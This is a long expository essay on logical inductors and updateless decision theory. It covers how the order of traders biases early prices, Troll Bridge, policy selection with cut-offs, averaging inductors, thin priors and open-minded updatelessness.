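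The auction also needs fewer bad experiments than exploring at a fixed rate. Suppose a safe option always pays 0.5 and a hypothesis in first place predicts a payoff of 1 for an action that pays nothing. Each time the hypothesis outbids the safe option, it loses more than 0.5. Its allowances over the first million days add up to about 14.4, so it can make the agent try the bad action at most 28 times. An agent that explored with a probability of 1% would try it about 10,000 times. But the auction agent still has to keep testing such a hypothesis forever, which would be unacceptable if a single test could be fatal.

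When two such agents play a game against each other, the theory doesn't determine which pattern of play they settle into. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agents can settle as close as we like to any pattern that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. In the prisoner's dilemma, one pair of agents might nearly always cooperate while another pair nearly always defects, and both pairs would meet the two conditions. The proof uses agents designed for the chosen pattern and doesn't involve the auction, so it shows that the conditions allow different outcomes, but not that reordering the auction's list would be enough to switch between them.

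### When a proof overrules every list

Troll Bridge is the opposite of the 5-and-10 example, because a proof makes the agent do worse. In 2017, Demski sketched an argument that the agent eventually refuses to cross even if its market starts with traders that favour crossing. *Troll Bridge*, a later introduction to the problem, credits the results to Eisenstat.

The argument works only if the agent stops crossing once a proof appears that crossing gives 0 points. Christiano's rich trader might keep the agent crossing, and Demski accepted that this could happen in a market that responds slowly to proofs.

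*Passing Troll Bridge* examines what happens in LIA. Once the proof is published, betting that crossing gives 0 points carries no risk, so traders that buy published theorems can place orders large enough to overwhelm the trader that favours crossing. The same gap in budgets that keeps the agent from taking the 5 would therefore keep it from crossing the bridge. The post claims only that LIA appears to allow this failure.

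The post then closes the gap by limiting how many shares a trader can buy or sell in a day, even when the trade is riskless. A trader with enough money can now keep the agent crossing. This "enforcer" starts to buy contracts on a safe crossing when their price falls below 51 cents, and would spend all its money by the time the price fell to 50.5 cents. As long as its money lasts, the market values crossing at more than 5.05 points, compared with 5 for staying, so the agent crosses.

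Other traders who sell to the enforcer lose money on average. If 1% of the agent's crossings are exploration, a contract pays 99 cents on average, but sellers get at most 51 cents for it. The enforcer therefore tends to get richer, and if it starts with enough money it will probably never run out.

This last step depends on a result about gamblers that the post's author was confident of but didn't prove. The argument also assumes that news of explosions doesn't reach the market sooner than news of safe crossings. Otherwise the enforcer could go broke while waiting to be paid for the safe crossings.

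With the new limit, the market is no longer strictly a logical inductor, because a trader that makes rapidly growing bets on settled sentences can exploit it. According to the post, it still has every good property that the 2016 paper proved for logical inductors. But the starting traders can now permanently determine what the agent does. An agent with a rich enough enforcer crosses the bridge, while one with rich enough pessimistic traders may never cross except to explore. The limit would also protect the trader that keeps the agent choosing the 5, since its contracts on the 10 remain void and nobody can place a large enough order against it.

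Demski has objected that loosening the connection between proofs and prices is an unprincipled way to get an agent across the bridge in the Troll Bridge problem. Traders could make free money by closing the gap between proofs and prices, so if we cared only about accurate beliefs, we should want them to close it. But closing it makes the agent's decisions worse, and no rule about good beliefs gives us a reason to leave it open.

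*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes a different solution, in which the agent's estimate of what *would* happen if it crossed is separate from the market's conditional probabilities. A proof that crossing leads to 0 points would then not force the agent to expect 0 points, so the argument would fail. This leaves the agent's beliefs as accurate as before and changes only how it uses them to choose. The starting traders still have influence, though, and Demski thinks the wrong distribution of money among them could make even this kind of agent refuse to cross.

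## The case for choosing the order on purpose

If the starting traders can permanently determine whether an agent crosses a bridge, a programmer has good reason to choose them carefully. Some writers treat the order of the traders as an inductive bias, something that leads a learner to favour some conclusions over others that fit its evidence equally well. On this view, every inductor needs a bias, and we should find out which biases lead to which behaviour instead of trying to remove them.

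### Order as inductive bias

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, an essay about large language models, proposes a version of this view in which a predictor combines the predictions of smaller predictors, and its biases come from the ones with the most weight. In a logical inductor, these are the traders with the most money.

An order of traders can strongly influence early prices and still produce a logical inductor. This is inconvenient for someone who wants to build one reliable agent, but attractive in a theory of what intelligent beings are like, because we expect equally intelligent beings to differ in character and interests. A criterion that fixed every price would not allow these differences.

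Another argument is that learners need a bias. Gilboa and Samuelson (2011), in *Subjectivity in Inductive Inference*, conclude that agents who use only objective, data-based rules are "doomed to ineffective learning", even with unlimited reasoning powers. For example, an agent might watch 20 bits alternate between 0 and 1. There are 1,024 ways to fill in the next ten bits, and 512 of them start with 0. If the agent treats them all as equally likely, it gives the next bit a probability of 1/2 of being 0, as it would after any other 20 bits. It can learn the pattern only if it favours some continuations from the start.

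LIA has no neutral setting either, because it has to put its infinitely many traders in some order and can't give them all the same weight.

It is less clear that a trader's wealth reflects the quality of its ideas. In *Towards a formal scientific epistemology*, Richard Ngo compares traders to scientific theories and their wealth to something like degrees of truth. A reader objected that LIA would work with any assignment of budgets, so the wealth has little meaning. The reader added that LIA must keep running every trader, however poor, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues' auction can ignore hypotheses that have run out of money. A bias in the auction therefore also saves computation, as human biases often do.

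The objection is right about starting money, and traders' wealth can reflect their success only later. At a cut-off on day 20, the distribution of money still mostly reflects the programmer's list. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* also accepts that traders don't yet give a satisfying account of inductive bias, but considers this a technical problem with LIA's construction that can probably be fixed.

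### Whether the agent prefers the 5

Garrabrant's agent takes $5 forever because a rich trader's bets against the $10 are always void. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* presents this as a failure. Taking the inductive-bias view, the reader who commented on Ngo's essay sees it as a sign that inductors can express strong biases, which is desirable in a theory meant to describe bounded reasoners.

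We could even say that the agent prefers the 5. The utility function in its program, which values the 10 twice as highly, would then poorly describe what the agent wants. A programmer could get an agent that takes the 10 just by listing the traders in a different order.

One way to tell a preference from a mistaken belief is to give the agent more information. A real preference for the 5 would remain after the agent learned what the 10 was worth. Garrabrant's agent instead starts taking the 10 by choice once it has explored enough, and in LIA a short published proof should have the same effect.

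A defender of the reading can reply that preferences are only a way to predict what an agent will do, so the preferences revealed by its choices are the only ones it has. If taking the 5 conflicted with the agent's own predictions, a wealthy trader would be pushing up the price of "the agent takes the 10" and might eventually overcome the bias.

But nothing conflicts in Garrabrant's example, because the market correctly predicts that the agent will take the 5. The rich trader's false bets are void, so the other traders can't profit from them. The example was built to prevent the correction that the reply relies on.

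A preference for the 5 also doesn't help us predict much. We inferred it from one repeated choice, so we can predict only that the agent will make that choice again. By contrast, the two agents in Omega's game with φ as the coin have markets with traders A and B in opposite orders. The agent with A at the top pays if the prize is above $150, and the agent with B at the top pays if it is above about $67. If we assume that both want only money, we can work backwards from these amounts to their prices for φ, 0.6 and 0.4, and then predict what each would do for any other prize or fee. If we said instead that the first agent dislikes paying Omega, we would still have to explain why it pays when the prize is $151.

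Treating a bias as a preference makes more sense for beliefs that can make themselves true. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* defines an agent's actions as beliefs that become more likely when the agent holds them. "I grab that glass of water" is an action because believing it leads the agent to do it. Goals are beliefs that the agent thinks are probable and that depend on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" is probable but not a goal, because nothing the agent does affects it.

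The essay suggests that a long-term goal could be a bias so strong that other beliefs adjust to fit it. Suppose a runner has a 20% chance of winning a race after training and no chance otherwise, and will train if they believe they will. A heavily weighted trader holds the price of "I will win" at 0.15. Coherence then requires the price of "I will train" to rise to 0.75, since 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. The runner will probably train as a result, so the bias acts as a desire to win.

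If the trader instead holds the price of winning at 0.3, changing the price of training can't make the prices coherent, because even a runner who is certain to train has only a 20% chance of winning. Another belief has to change, such as the estimate of how much training helps, and the bias then becomes a false belief about running.

The rich trader in Garrabrant's example bets that the 10 is worth nothing, but the agent believing this doesn't make it true. Likewise, the agent's beliefs can't change whether the digit of π in Omega's game is even. When a frozen policy relies on a biased price for a sentence whose truth doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs, calling the bias a preference doesn't explain why the agent should act on it.

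### Starting from human beliefs

A programmer who accepts that some bias is necessary still has to choose one. Martín Soto doubts that any general rule can determine which early beliefs an agent should trust. He would use human beliefs and the problems we expect to face to guide the choice.

With Demski's logarithmic cut-off, only the first 20 traders can affect the policy for day 1,000,000, so the programmer could choose 20 by hand that most people would trust. One might buy published theorems, another might correct inconsistent prices, and a third might price remote digits of π at their long-run frequencies.

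Sometimes several of the first traders need to be sensible, not just the first one. In Omega's game with a $120 prize, the agent pays only if the price of "the digit is even" is below about 0.545. Suppose each trader orders an amount equal to its target minus the price, and no trader is running short of budget. The sensible traders have a target of 0.5 and, in the worst case, all the others have a target of 1. If the first three traders are sensible, the day-20 price could be as high as 0.56, and the agent would refuse to pay. If the first four are sensible, the price is at most about 0.53, so the agent pays.

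Human beliefs also contain knowledge that a policy is supposed to ignore. People have already calculated the 10,000th digit of π, so traders built with all our knowledge would price it correctly on their first day, and the agent would refuse to pay Omega. The programmer has to leave that digit out, and so must know in advance that an agent might face a game about it. This is why Soto's advice refers to our circumstances as well as our beliefs. Needing this foresight is a weakness of the advice, because the programmer may not foresee the problem that matters.

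### Ordering by complexity

Listing the simplest traders first would depend less on the programmer's judgement. Ngo describes logical induction as if it already listed traders "in order of simplicity", but LIA allows that order without requiring it.

We can choose a programming language and list its programs from shortest to longest, with ties in alphabetical order. Each trader first appears at its shortest program, and any longer versions come later. We can make this list without calculating the length of each trader's shortest program, which no program can do for every trader.

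This order also disadvantages traders with ready-made answers. A trader whose program includes a table of 100 unrelated yes-or-no answers needs about 100 extra bits. If each trader's weight is 2^(-ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its program in bits, the table divides the trader's weight by about 10^30. Ngo makes the same point about Solomonoff induction, where an extra bit can encode information about old evidence but also halves a hypothesis's prior probability.

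The rule still leaves the programmer to decide whether short, slow programs should come before long, fast ones. LIA lists each program with a time limit, and simplicity alone doesn't determine whether a 20-bit program that needs n^10 steps should come before a 40-bit program that needs n^2.

The choice of language matters more. Suppose A and B are the only traders in φ and each has a shortest program of 10 bits. If each trader's weight is 2^(-ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its shortest program, the price of φ is 0.5 once both are in the market. Now suppose we invent a language in which the bit 0 means "run trader A" and an initial 1 means "run the remaining bits as a program in the old language". A's shortest program is then one bit long and B's is 11, so A's weight is 1,024 times B's and the price is almost 0.8. In Omega's $120 game, an agent that used the old language would pay and one that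 used the new language would refuse.

We could do this for any trader, so ordering by complexity can put any trader at the top. Switching between the two languages changes the weights by at most a constant factor, as in Solomonoff induction, but a factor of about a thousand is enough to reverse an early policy.

Even languages chosen in good faith differ in what they make easy to write. If a language has a built-in command for the digits of π, programs for traders that bet on those digits could easily be more than ten bits shorter. Agreeing to use a well-known language would prevent deliberate cheating, but it wouldn't show that the language's built-in commands are the right ones to favour.

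People are also bad at judging complexity. A reader of Ngo's essay wrote that scientists range from imperfect to "atrociously bad" at it, and suggested treating Solomonoff induction as the ideal but assuming we can only measure complexity with a very noisy ruler. With weights of 2^(-ℓ), an error of ten bits in ℓ changes a trader's weight by a factor of about a thousand, so even moderate measurement errors would leave the early prices largely to chance.

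Another reader argued that simplicity matters only as a rough guide to how well a model would predict data it hasn't seen, so we should measure prediction directly. For a logical inductor, this could mean testing traders on known theorems and listing the most successful first.

Ngo's discussion of old evidence shows two difficulties with such a test. First, a trader may have been written with the old theorems in mind, and one that contains a table of them would get a perfect score. The programmer would have to test traders on theorems their authors had not seen, which is hard when the list contains every possible program. Second, trades move prices. In Solomonoff induction, we can check how a new hypothesis would have done on old data without changing anything else. A new trader would have changed the prices at which everyone traded, so it seems we would need to rerun the whole market.

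A programmer could avoid ordering the traders by using a finite list, such as all traders with programs of up to 20 bits. These traders could all start on day 1 with the same weight, so their order would make no difference. But the market would then be protected only against the traders on the list, so it might not be a logical inductor. The choice of programming language would still determine which traders had programs short enough to be included.

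### Averaging over orders

We could run the market with several orders and average their prices instead of choosing one order. On day 2, the price of φ is 0.6 with A at the top and 0.4 with B at the top. The average is 0.5, which favours neither trader.

This may not give us a logical inductor. Sam Eisenstat asked whether every average of two logical inductors over the same deductive process is also one, and Garrabrant (2016), in *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, proved that the answer is no. (A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.)

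The proof starts with any logical inductor P and a sequence of sentences about its prices. The nth sentence, φ_n, is true exactly when P's price for φ_n on day n is below 1/2. If that price were well above 1/2, φ_n would be false and a trader could profit by selling it. If it were well below 1/2, φ_n would be true and a trader could profit by buying it. P's price for φ_n on day n therefore approaches 1/2.

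Garrabrant then builds a second inductor, Q, with the usual algorithm but a much higher time limit for its traders. These traders have time to run P, look up its price for φ_n, and check whether φ_n is true. Q's price for φ_n on day n therefore gets close to 1 when φ_n is true and close to 0 when it is false. Q is also a logical inductor, because its list still includes all the ordinary efficient traders.

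When we average the two markets, the price of φ_n is about 75 cents if φ_n is true and about 25 cents if it is false. A trader can therefore tell from the price whether φ_n is true, without running P. It buys a share at 75 cents or sells one at 25 cents, waits for the deductive process to settle the sentence, and then looks for the next one. It makes about 25 cents on each bet and never has more than one open. After 1,000 bets it has made about $250, and its gains keep growing, so it exploits the averaged market.

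Averaging the two markets creates this fault, which neither has alone. Traders can't learn the answer from P's price, and they have nothing to gain from learning it from Q's price, which already reflects it. The averaged price reveals the answer through Q's price, but P's price keeps the average away from the answer, so a trader can profit by correcting it.

The proof uses two inductors whose traders have very different time limits, so it doesn't cover two markets with the same traders in different orders. A reader asked whether averages might work for inductors that can see each other's prices, but the discussion doesn't settle this.

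We can avoid the problem by averaging the traders' weights before the market opens, instead of averaging the prices afterwards. In the two orders, A has weights of 1/2 and 1/4, and B has weights of 1/4 and 1/2. Giving each trader 3/8 produces a day-2 price of 0.5. If we do this for the whole list and let each trader enter on the earlier of its two starting days, every weight is still positive and the total is finite. Those are the conditions the LIA proof requires, so the result is a logical inductor.

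The programmer still has to decide how much each order counts. If the order with A first gets a fraction m of the mixture, the day-2 price is 0.4 + 0.2m. In Omega's $120 game, the agent pays when m is 0.7 and refuses when it is 0.75.

Counting all orders equally works only for a finite part of the list, because infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 ways to arrange the first 20 traders, and averaging the weights over all of them gives each trader about 1/20. But the programmer still has to choose which 20 traders to treat equally.

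A comment on Garrabrant's proof describes a case in which averages do work. It uses the setting of Kosoy's theorem, where gamblers bet against a forecaster, but considers only a restricted class that it calls convex gamblers. For any fixed weighting of these gamblers, there is a natural convex set of forecasters that none of the gamblers can beat. After any history of observations, the acceptable forecasts are those that minimize a convex, or bowl-shaped, function. If two forecasts minimize this function, so does every forecast between them.

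A and B show why the kind of gambler matters. With A at the top, finding the exact day-2 price is the same as minimizing

1/2 × (0.8 − p)² + 1/4 × (0.2 − p)²,

which has a single lowest point at 0.6. By contrast, a trader that orders p − 0.5 shares, buying high and selling low, has exact fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1, but not at the prices between them. Two markets could post 0 and 0.5, and their average of 0.25 would not be a fixed point.

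The convex set in the comment belongs to one fixed weighting. It lets us average forecasts that suit that weighting, such as those that result from different search orders. It doesn't give us a way to average over weightings, and somebody still has to choose a weighting.

Logical inductors can disagree forever in their limiting prices, so we can also ask whether a weighted average of two inductors' limits is itself the limit of some inductor. As noted in the discussion of Garrabrant's proof, this can't always be true, so the set of limits isn't convex. Two different limits have uncountably many weighted averages, one for each real number between 0 and 1, but there are only countably many programs and therefore only countably many logical inductors. The discussion leaves open the more interesting question of whether every average with computable weights is the limit of some inductor.

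### Pooling two agents' traders

Two agents that already have their own markets might try to merge them. Soto considers agents that disagree about how their choices are correlated with a third agent's. As one option, Soto suggests taking the traders from both inductors, selecting those that have done best in their own markets, and using their combined bets. A reader compared this to Oesterheld and colleagues' auction. Soto agreed, but noted that the auction's hypotheses also make the decisions, while these traders only supply beliefs. Other ways of merging take fewer resources and require the agents to share less.

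Selecting traders this way would let their records count for more than their original places. But profits in different markets are hard to compare. Suppose φ is true. In the market with A at the top, the price is 0.6, so A buys 0.2 shares and gains 8 cents a day. In the market with B at the top, the price is 0.4, so A buys 0.4 shares and gains 24 cents a day. A has the same opinion in both markets but makes three times as much where the price is further from that opinion. If the price were already 0.8, A would make nothing and might not be selected.

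Ngo raises a similar problem with using wealth to measure truth. The largest profits come from betting against the consensus, so a contrarian trader can get richer than a conformist one that is right more often. If many traders share the same good idea, each may end up with little money. The agents could instead compare what each trader would have predicted on the same set of settled sentences, but some traders make no predictions and only look for inconsistent prices.

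Pooling could help the two agents that lost $100 because each demanded $60. If they averaged their traders' weights before choosing their policies, both would price φ at 0.5, demand $50, and get it. But each agent has a reason to bring traders that support its own claim. If the first agent replaced A in its list with a trader whose target was 1, the shared price would rise to about 0.57, and that agent could demand about $57, leaving about $43 for the other.

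Checking the traders' records on day 2 would not expose this, because the deductive process has not settled φ and the traders have almost no record on anything else. The agents could wait for more results to compare, but an agent has a reason not to wait if it wants to commit before its opponent does.

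## Whether later reasoning can correct an early choice

An agent that chooses its policy on day 2 can choose to pay Omega, to refuse, or to think until day 50 and decide then. It would matter much less which traders came first if the agent waited whenever early prices were unreliable, but those same prices determine whether it waits.

### Waiting as a policy

*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* notes that an agent with very little time to pick a policy can always choose to wait and pick again.

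Take Omega's $120 game with φ as the coin. At the exact day-2 prices, an agent with trader A at the top of its list refuses to pay, and an agent with trader B at the top pays. Now add the policy of waiting until day 50 and paying only if the price of φ is then below 0.545. Suppose the agent with A at the top expects a day-50 price of either 0.3 or 0.9, with equal probability, and the agent with B at the top expects 0.1 or 0.7. These average 0.6 and 0.4, the prices the agents have now. Suppose also that each agent trusts whichever price it gets, and that Omega predicts what the agent would do at that price. The policies then have these values:

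| Trader at the top | Pay | Refuse | Decide on day 50 | Decide once φ is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −$12 | $0 | $27 | $0 |
| B | $32 | $0 | $49 | $0 |

With A at the top, paying is worth $54 if the price falls to 0.3, and the agent refuses to pay if the price rises to 0.9, so waiting is worth half of $54, or $27. Both agents now prefer to wait. If later traders have brought both prices close to 0.5 by day 50, both agents will pay, and the order of the list will have made no difference.

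The last column shows that an agent can also wait too long. Once it knows that φ is true, it refuses to pay. Omega predicts this and gives it nothing if φ is false. So besides knowing that its prices are poor, the agent needs some idea of when they will improve and what else it will have learned by then.

### UDT 2

In *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, Wei Dai (2011) proposed an agent that treats thinking time as part of its decision. Dai starts from a prisoner's dilemma between two updateless agents, one with 10^100 steps to decide and the other with vastly more. The agent with more steps is likely to simulate the other while deciding. It then treats the other's answer as fixed and defects.

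Dai's solution is for both agents to turn themselves into a new program before this happens. The program simulates the two original agents and cooperates only if both become it within a time limit. If the faster agent simulates the slower one now, it learns that the slower one will defect unless the faster one converts too.

UDT 2 looks for such programs by running a module that keeps refining its beliefs about mathematics, and interrupting it at regular intervals. At each interruption, the agent estimates how well it would do by becoming each possible program at that moment, and becomes the one with the highest estimate. One of these programs runs the module for another period and then repeats the comparison, so the agent keeps thinking for as long as it estimates, from its current beliefs, that doing so is best.

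Thinking longer can hurt an agent even when computing time is free. In another of Dai's examples, Omega predicts that an agent will take only one box if an exact simulation of it makes that choice within 10^100 steps. The real agent has 10^200 free steps. If it uses them all before deciding, Omega will not have predicted that it would take only one box, even if it eventually does.

Dai never formulated UDT 2 precisely and was "not very happy with it". Demski sees policy selection as a similar idea that we can define exactly, in which the function f determines how updateless the agent is.

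Repeated interruptions also give the agent more chances to stop too early. If there is an independent 5% chance at each interruption that its beliefs wrongly favour an immediate choice, an agent that should wait through 20 interruptions has about a 64% chance of stopping before the end.

### What the early prices have to get right

An agent that can wait doesn't need good early beliefs about everything. According to *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, its early beliefs must at least reflect how poor they are, so that it doesn't commit to a policy too early.

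Demski, Hsia and Rapoport need a similar condition in *Understanding Trust* (2025) to prove that a certain kind of updateless agent never prefers to modify itself. The agent must value "I will do whatever looks best at the time" at least as highly as the best action it can name now. They consider this a rather strong assumption and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

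LIA's day-2 prices needn't meet this condition. The $27 value of waiting depends on the price of the sentence "the day-50 price of φ will be below 0.545". Traders A and B trade only φ, so this sentence has a price of 0 on day 2. An agent that treats this price as a probability concludes that it would refuse on day 50, so it values waiting at $0. With B at the top, the agent pays at once for an expected $32. With A at the top, it has no reason to prefer waiting to refusing, so the two agents again follow opposite policies.

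The programmer can also list a trader that makes the market confident that its mistaken price will last. As before, the trader is at the top of the list, does nothing until day 20, and is followed by 19 idle programs. The trader's target is 0.9 for φ and 0.99 for "the price of φ will still be above 0.89 on day 1,000". On day 20 both prices will be within 0.2 cents of these targets, so the agent will refuse and expect to gain almost nothing from waiting. A different top trader could make waiting look best every time, until the market had learned the digit that Omega was asking about.

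In the discussion of Demski's proposal, Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for games like Omega's at the beginning and deciding immediately how to respond. Demski replied that a market's initial beliefs wouldn't be good enough to detect these games or decide what to do about them.

Waiting does make the programmer's task easier, because the early market then needs sensible prices only for a few sentences about its own reliability, not for every policy. One well-chosen trader near the top might provide those prices, but the programmer still has to put it there. Forcing the agent to wait regardless of its prices would only move the cut-off later.

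### Self-trust in the limit

Some theorems about logical inductors describe how a market's prices relate to its own later prices. Let g(n) be a later day that we can calculate from n, such as 2n, and let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on be sentences that a program can write out quickly. One theorem says that the difference

P_n(φ_n) − E_n(price of φ_n on day g(n))

shrinks to 0 as n grows. In the long run, then, the market doesn't expect its price to move in any particular direction.

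Roughly speaking, another theorem says that if the market assumes its later price for φ_n will be above p, it now gives φ_n a probability of at least about p. It treats its own later confidence as evidence. (It can still rightly distrust its later price for a sentence about that same price. For example, "this sentence will cost less than 50 cents on day g(n)" is false if its price that day is high.)

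These results hold only as n goes to infinity. Since we can replace the prices on day 20 with any belief state and still have a logical inductor, the market could price φ at 0.6 that day while its expectation of the day-40 price is 0.1. The theorems would never help an agent with a fixed cut-off on day 20. They would eventually help an agent with a logarithmic cut-off, but if the market first had reasonable self-trust on day 100, that agent would not use the day-100 prices until about day 10^30.

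The value of waiting depends on how far the price might move, but the first theorem concerns only the average later price. Even if the theorem held exactly on day 20, the agent couldn't decide from it alone whether to wait. A price certain to stay at 0.6 has the same average as one equally likely to become 0.3 or 0.9, but waiting is worth nothing in the first case and $27 in the second.

The market can learn how much its prices tend to move, because each later price eventually becomes available to it. If the later prices become available soon enough, its predictions of them have no long-run bias that an efficient trader could detect. But this guarantee doesn't apply to day 20 either.

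### Adding more stages

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) explains why an early agent finds it hard to trust a later one. An agent that is unsure only about what it will observe can write down a response to each possible observation, and its later self can follow the instructions without thinking. An agent that is unsure about mathematics can't do this. It has to choose a complicated program to run later, and so hands control to a more powerful agent that it doesn't understand.

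Richard Ngo's suggestion of using day f(f(n)) to decide how to use day f(n) doesn't make that handover any smaller. It adds a stage before day 20, but an agent acting on day 1,000,000 still has to go from the prices of day 20 to those of day 1,000,000. If we keep taking logarithms, the stages fall on days 20, 4, 2 and 1, so the first trader, or even MarketMaker's search order, determines the first decision. Soto warned about this kind of silly early decision.

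We could instead add stages between day 20 and day 1,000,000, so that each market passes the choice to one that is only slightly more advanced. But the day-20 market would still determine whether the process starts, and each handover would move the final choice closer to the point where the market's prices already reflect Omega's digit.

*Predictable Exploration* describes a similar two-stage method, in which the goal is to find the earliest stage that we can safely give any power. The agent should decide as early as it sensibly can, without "losing everything to the madness of the early stages", though the essay notes that it isn't clear what "sensible" should mean. One reader explained that early stages are attractive because an agent deciding early can still choose to put the matter off, whereas it can't move a late decision earlier.

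For some problems, there may be a suitable day to choose. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has to choose early enough for the predictor to follow its reasoning, but late enough to recognise that the predictor is reliable. According to a comment on the essay, an agent relying only on proofs is very unlikely to have such a moment. A logical inductor probably has one, because it can learn to trust a stronger reasoner before it can check that reasoner's work. The traders at the top of its list would still affect when that moment came.

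### Thin priors

Another approach is to look for beliefs that an agent could use without choosing a cut-off. Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem: thin logical priors*, asks for a prior that reflects the consequences of policies and can learn from computations, but takes in a new mathematical fact only when the agent explicitly conditions on it. Thinking for longer would make the prior's probabilities more precise without adding any facts. The agent could then use the prior to choose its policy at any time and still pay Omega. Some facts could be built in from the start, but the agent would then refuse to pay in games about those facts.

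Benson-Tilsen contrasts this with a small prior, a finite belief state that an agent computes once and then uses to decide what to compute next. An agent with a fixed cut-off essentially has a small prior. Such an agent is stable, but we can say only that it does whatever looked best at one moment. Benson-Tilsen would accept a small prior that we understood well and that contained enough information for the agent to learn from later computations. With a logical inductor, we would again face the problem of getting sensible prices on an early day.

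The traders in a logical inductor learn facts by themselves, so its prices aren't a thin prior. By day 10^100, the price of a sentence about the 10^100th binary digit of π is close to 0 or 1, and we can't use the market to find what the price would have been if the calculation had come out differently.

Hiding the theorems from the traders doesn't help. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a kind of inductor that isn't told which mathematical theory it is in. It still learns the digits of π, because a short program can produce them. A string that matches π for a long time and then differs takes longer to describe, so the inductor assigns it a lower probability.

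*Doubts about Updatelessness* gives a reason to think that no inductor of this kind has a clear answer to "what if the digit were different?" The inductor's traders include programs that calculate π by well-known methods, by methods nobody has invented yet, by random sampling, and in encrypted form. Others check their own work and report an error if someone has flipped a bit. To fool them all, Omega would have to change everything connected with the digit, and eventually all of mathematics. Nesov's assumption that knowledge of a remote digit stays in one part of a mind therefore fails for an inductor.

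Omega could change only the calculations it recognised. The agent's payoff would then depend on which traders had the most money. Suppose the digit is odd, so Omega rewards agents that would have paid if the digit were even. Two inductors know the digit is odd. Each pays when Omega's request contradicts what the inductor knows, because the inductor concludes that the situation isn't real.

In one inductor, most of the money belongs to traders whose calculations Omega can't recognise. When Omega imagines an even digit, this inductor still believes the digit is odd, so it pays and earns the reward. The other inductor's richest traders use methods that Omega does recognise. In the imagined case, those methods give an even digit, so the inductor refuses to pay and gets nothing. The two inductors could have the same prices for the digit in reality and still get different payoffs because of their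 traders. The essay calls the problem unfair because Omega rewards how an agent thinks instead of what it does.

Policy selection can avoid this difficulty if Omega only feeds different prices into the frozen policy and leaves the traders alone, but policy selection then needs a cut-off again.

Finding a thin prior might not remove all the arbitrariness either. Benson-Tilsen suspects that what counts as a good one depends partly on human judgement. A reader agreed, but thought we should at least be able to find one that is "not actively bad". The reader also warned that some traders might deliberately predict badly to influence whoever relies on the market. We might then distrust the market's prices even after it has had time to learn everything we know.

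### Using new information by default

Demski and colleagues (2025) look for conditions under which an updateless agent would use later information unless it had a good reason not to. Their example is a version of Omega's game in which the coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely. Omega asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads, and pays it $100 if the coin lands tails and the agent would have paid after heads. Before the real toss, the agent sees some practice tosses.

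Suppose all 20 practice tosses are heads. The probability of heads on the next toss is then 21/22, and paying is worth −$10 × 21/22 + $100 × 1/22 = −$5. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing these 20 tosses, the agent should use the evidence and refuse. But if Omega averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the evidence and pay. The agent should therefore use a piece of information when Omega takes it as given in its prediction.

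*Doubts about Updatelessness* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler example. Omega gives an agent $2 if a bit is 1, provided the agent would have paid $1 if the bit were 0. A second bit matches the first 75% of the time. An agent that is always willing to pay gains 50 cents on average. An agent that looks at the second bit and is willing to pay only if it is 1 gains 62.5 cents on average, as long as Omega leaves the second bit unchanged when imagining the other outcome of the first.

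To generalise this, Demski and colleagues divide the value of a choice between the observations o that the agent might make:

E(U | choice) = Σ_o P(o | choice) × E(U | choice, o).

If what the agent does after one observation has almost no effect on the other terms or on any of the probabilities, it can do what is best given that observation. The agent could then use new prices for most decisions and keep to its early policy only in games like Omega's. The early prices would still have to be right about which choices affect which cases, so a bad list could lead the agent to misjudge which information to use.

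Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to get this behaviour from a logical inductor. One difficulty is that the agent's "observation" is now a whole later belief state, and a sentence listing all the prices in a belief state is much longer than any sentence priced in that state. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor with extra rules for such long sentences, and Demski and colleagues conjecture that this modification, together with some further conditions, would be enough.

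### Reopening a policy

All the methods described so far keep the early choice. *Open-minded updatelessness* lets an agent change its policy when it thinks of a possibility it had missed. The agent asks what probability it should have given that possibility at the start, and switches to the policy that would have been best given that probability.

The essay's example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a driver who can predict her choice. Suppose Alice wins $10 if only the other driver swerves, gets nothing if she swerves, and loses $100 in a crash. She assumes that the other driver will swerve if they predict that she won't, so she commits to driving straight. The other driver then drives straight too, and Alice realizes that some drivers never swerve.

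If Alice should have given drivers who never swerve a probability of c, her original policy was worth 10(1 − c) − 100c dollars, which is positive only if c is below 1/11. With c at 0.2 it is −$12, so an open-minded Alice swerves. A sane opponent who foresees this can drive straight to make her consider that some drivers never swerve. Alice could prevent this by never reconsidering, but she would then crash into anyone who really never swerves. The essay shows that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that its revised prior favours. It favours accepting some exploitation.

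A logical inductor gains new possibilities when traders start to trade sentences that had a price of 0. An open-minded agent could then ask what the day-20 prices of those sentences should have been, and choose its policy again. This would help an agent that had never considered how much its price for φ might change. But it wouldn't correct a poor estimate of a possibility the market had already priced, such as the day-20 price of 0.6 that resulted from trader A being at the top.

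Reverse Bayesianism, one rule for revising a prior, would preserve such errors. Under this rule, when an agent thinks of a new possibility, the old ones keep their relative probabilities. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.6 to a program outputting 0 and 0.4 to it outputting 1, then realises that it could also output 2. If the agent gives the new possibility 0.1, the others become 0.54 and 0.36. Their ratio is still 3 to 2, even if it came only from the order of the traders. The essay reports objections to this rule and leaves open how to set the new prior. It also leaves for later work the case of agents whose priors don't rest on any reasonable principle, which could include an agent using LIA's early prices.

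An agent might also choose to stop being open-minded, for example because other agents can predict a fixed policy more easily. If it made that choice early, the traders at the top of its list would determine whether it could ever reconsider that policy.

### The dispute over trapped priors

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) argues that an agent can't have all the benefits of both learning and early commitment. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, since it learns as much as any other agent and responds as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the past self still has to decide which actions should depend on which information, and may decide badly.

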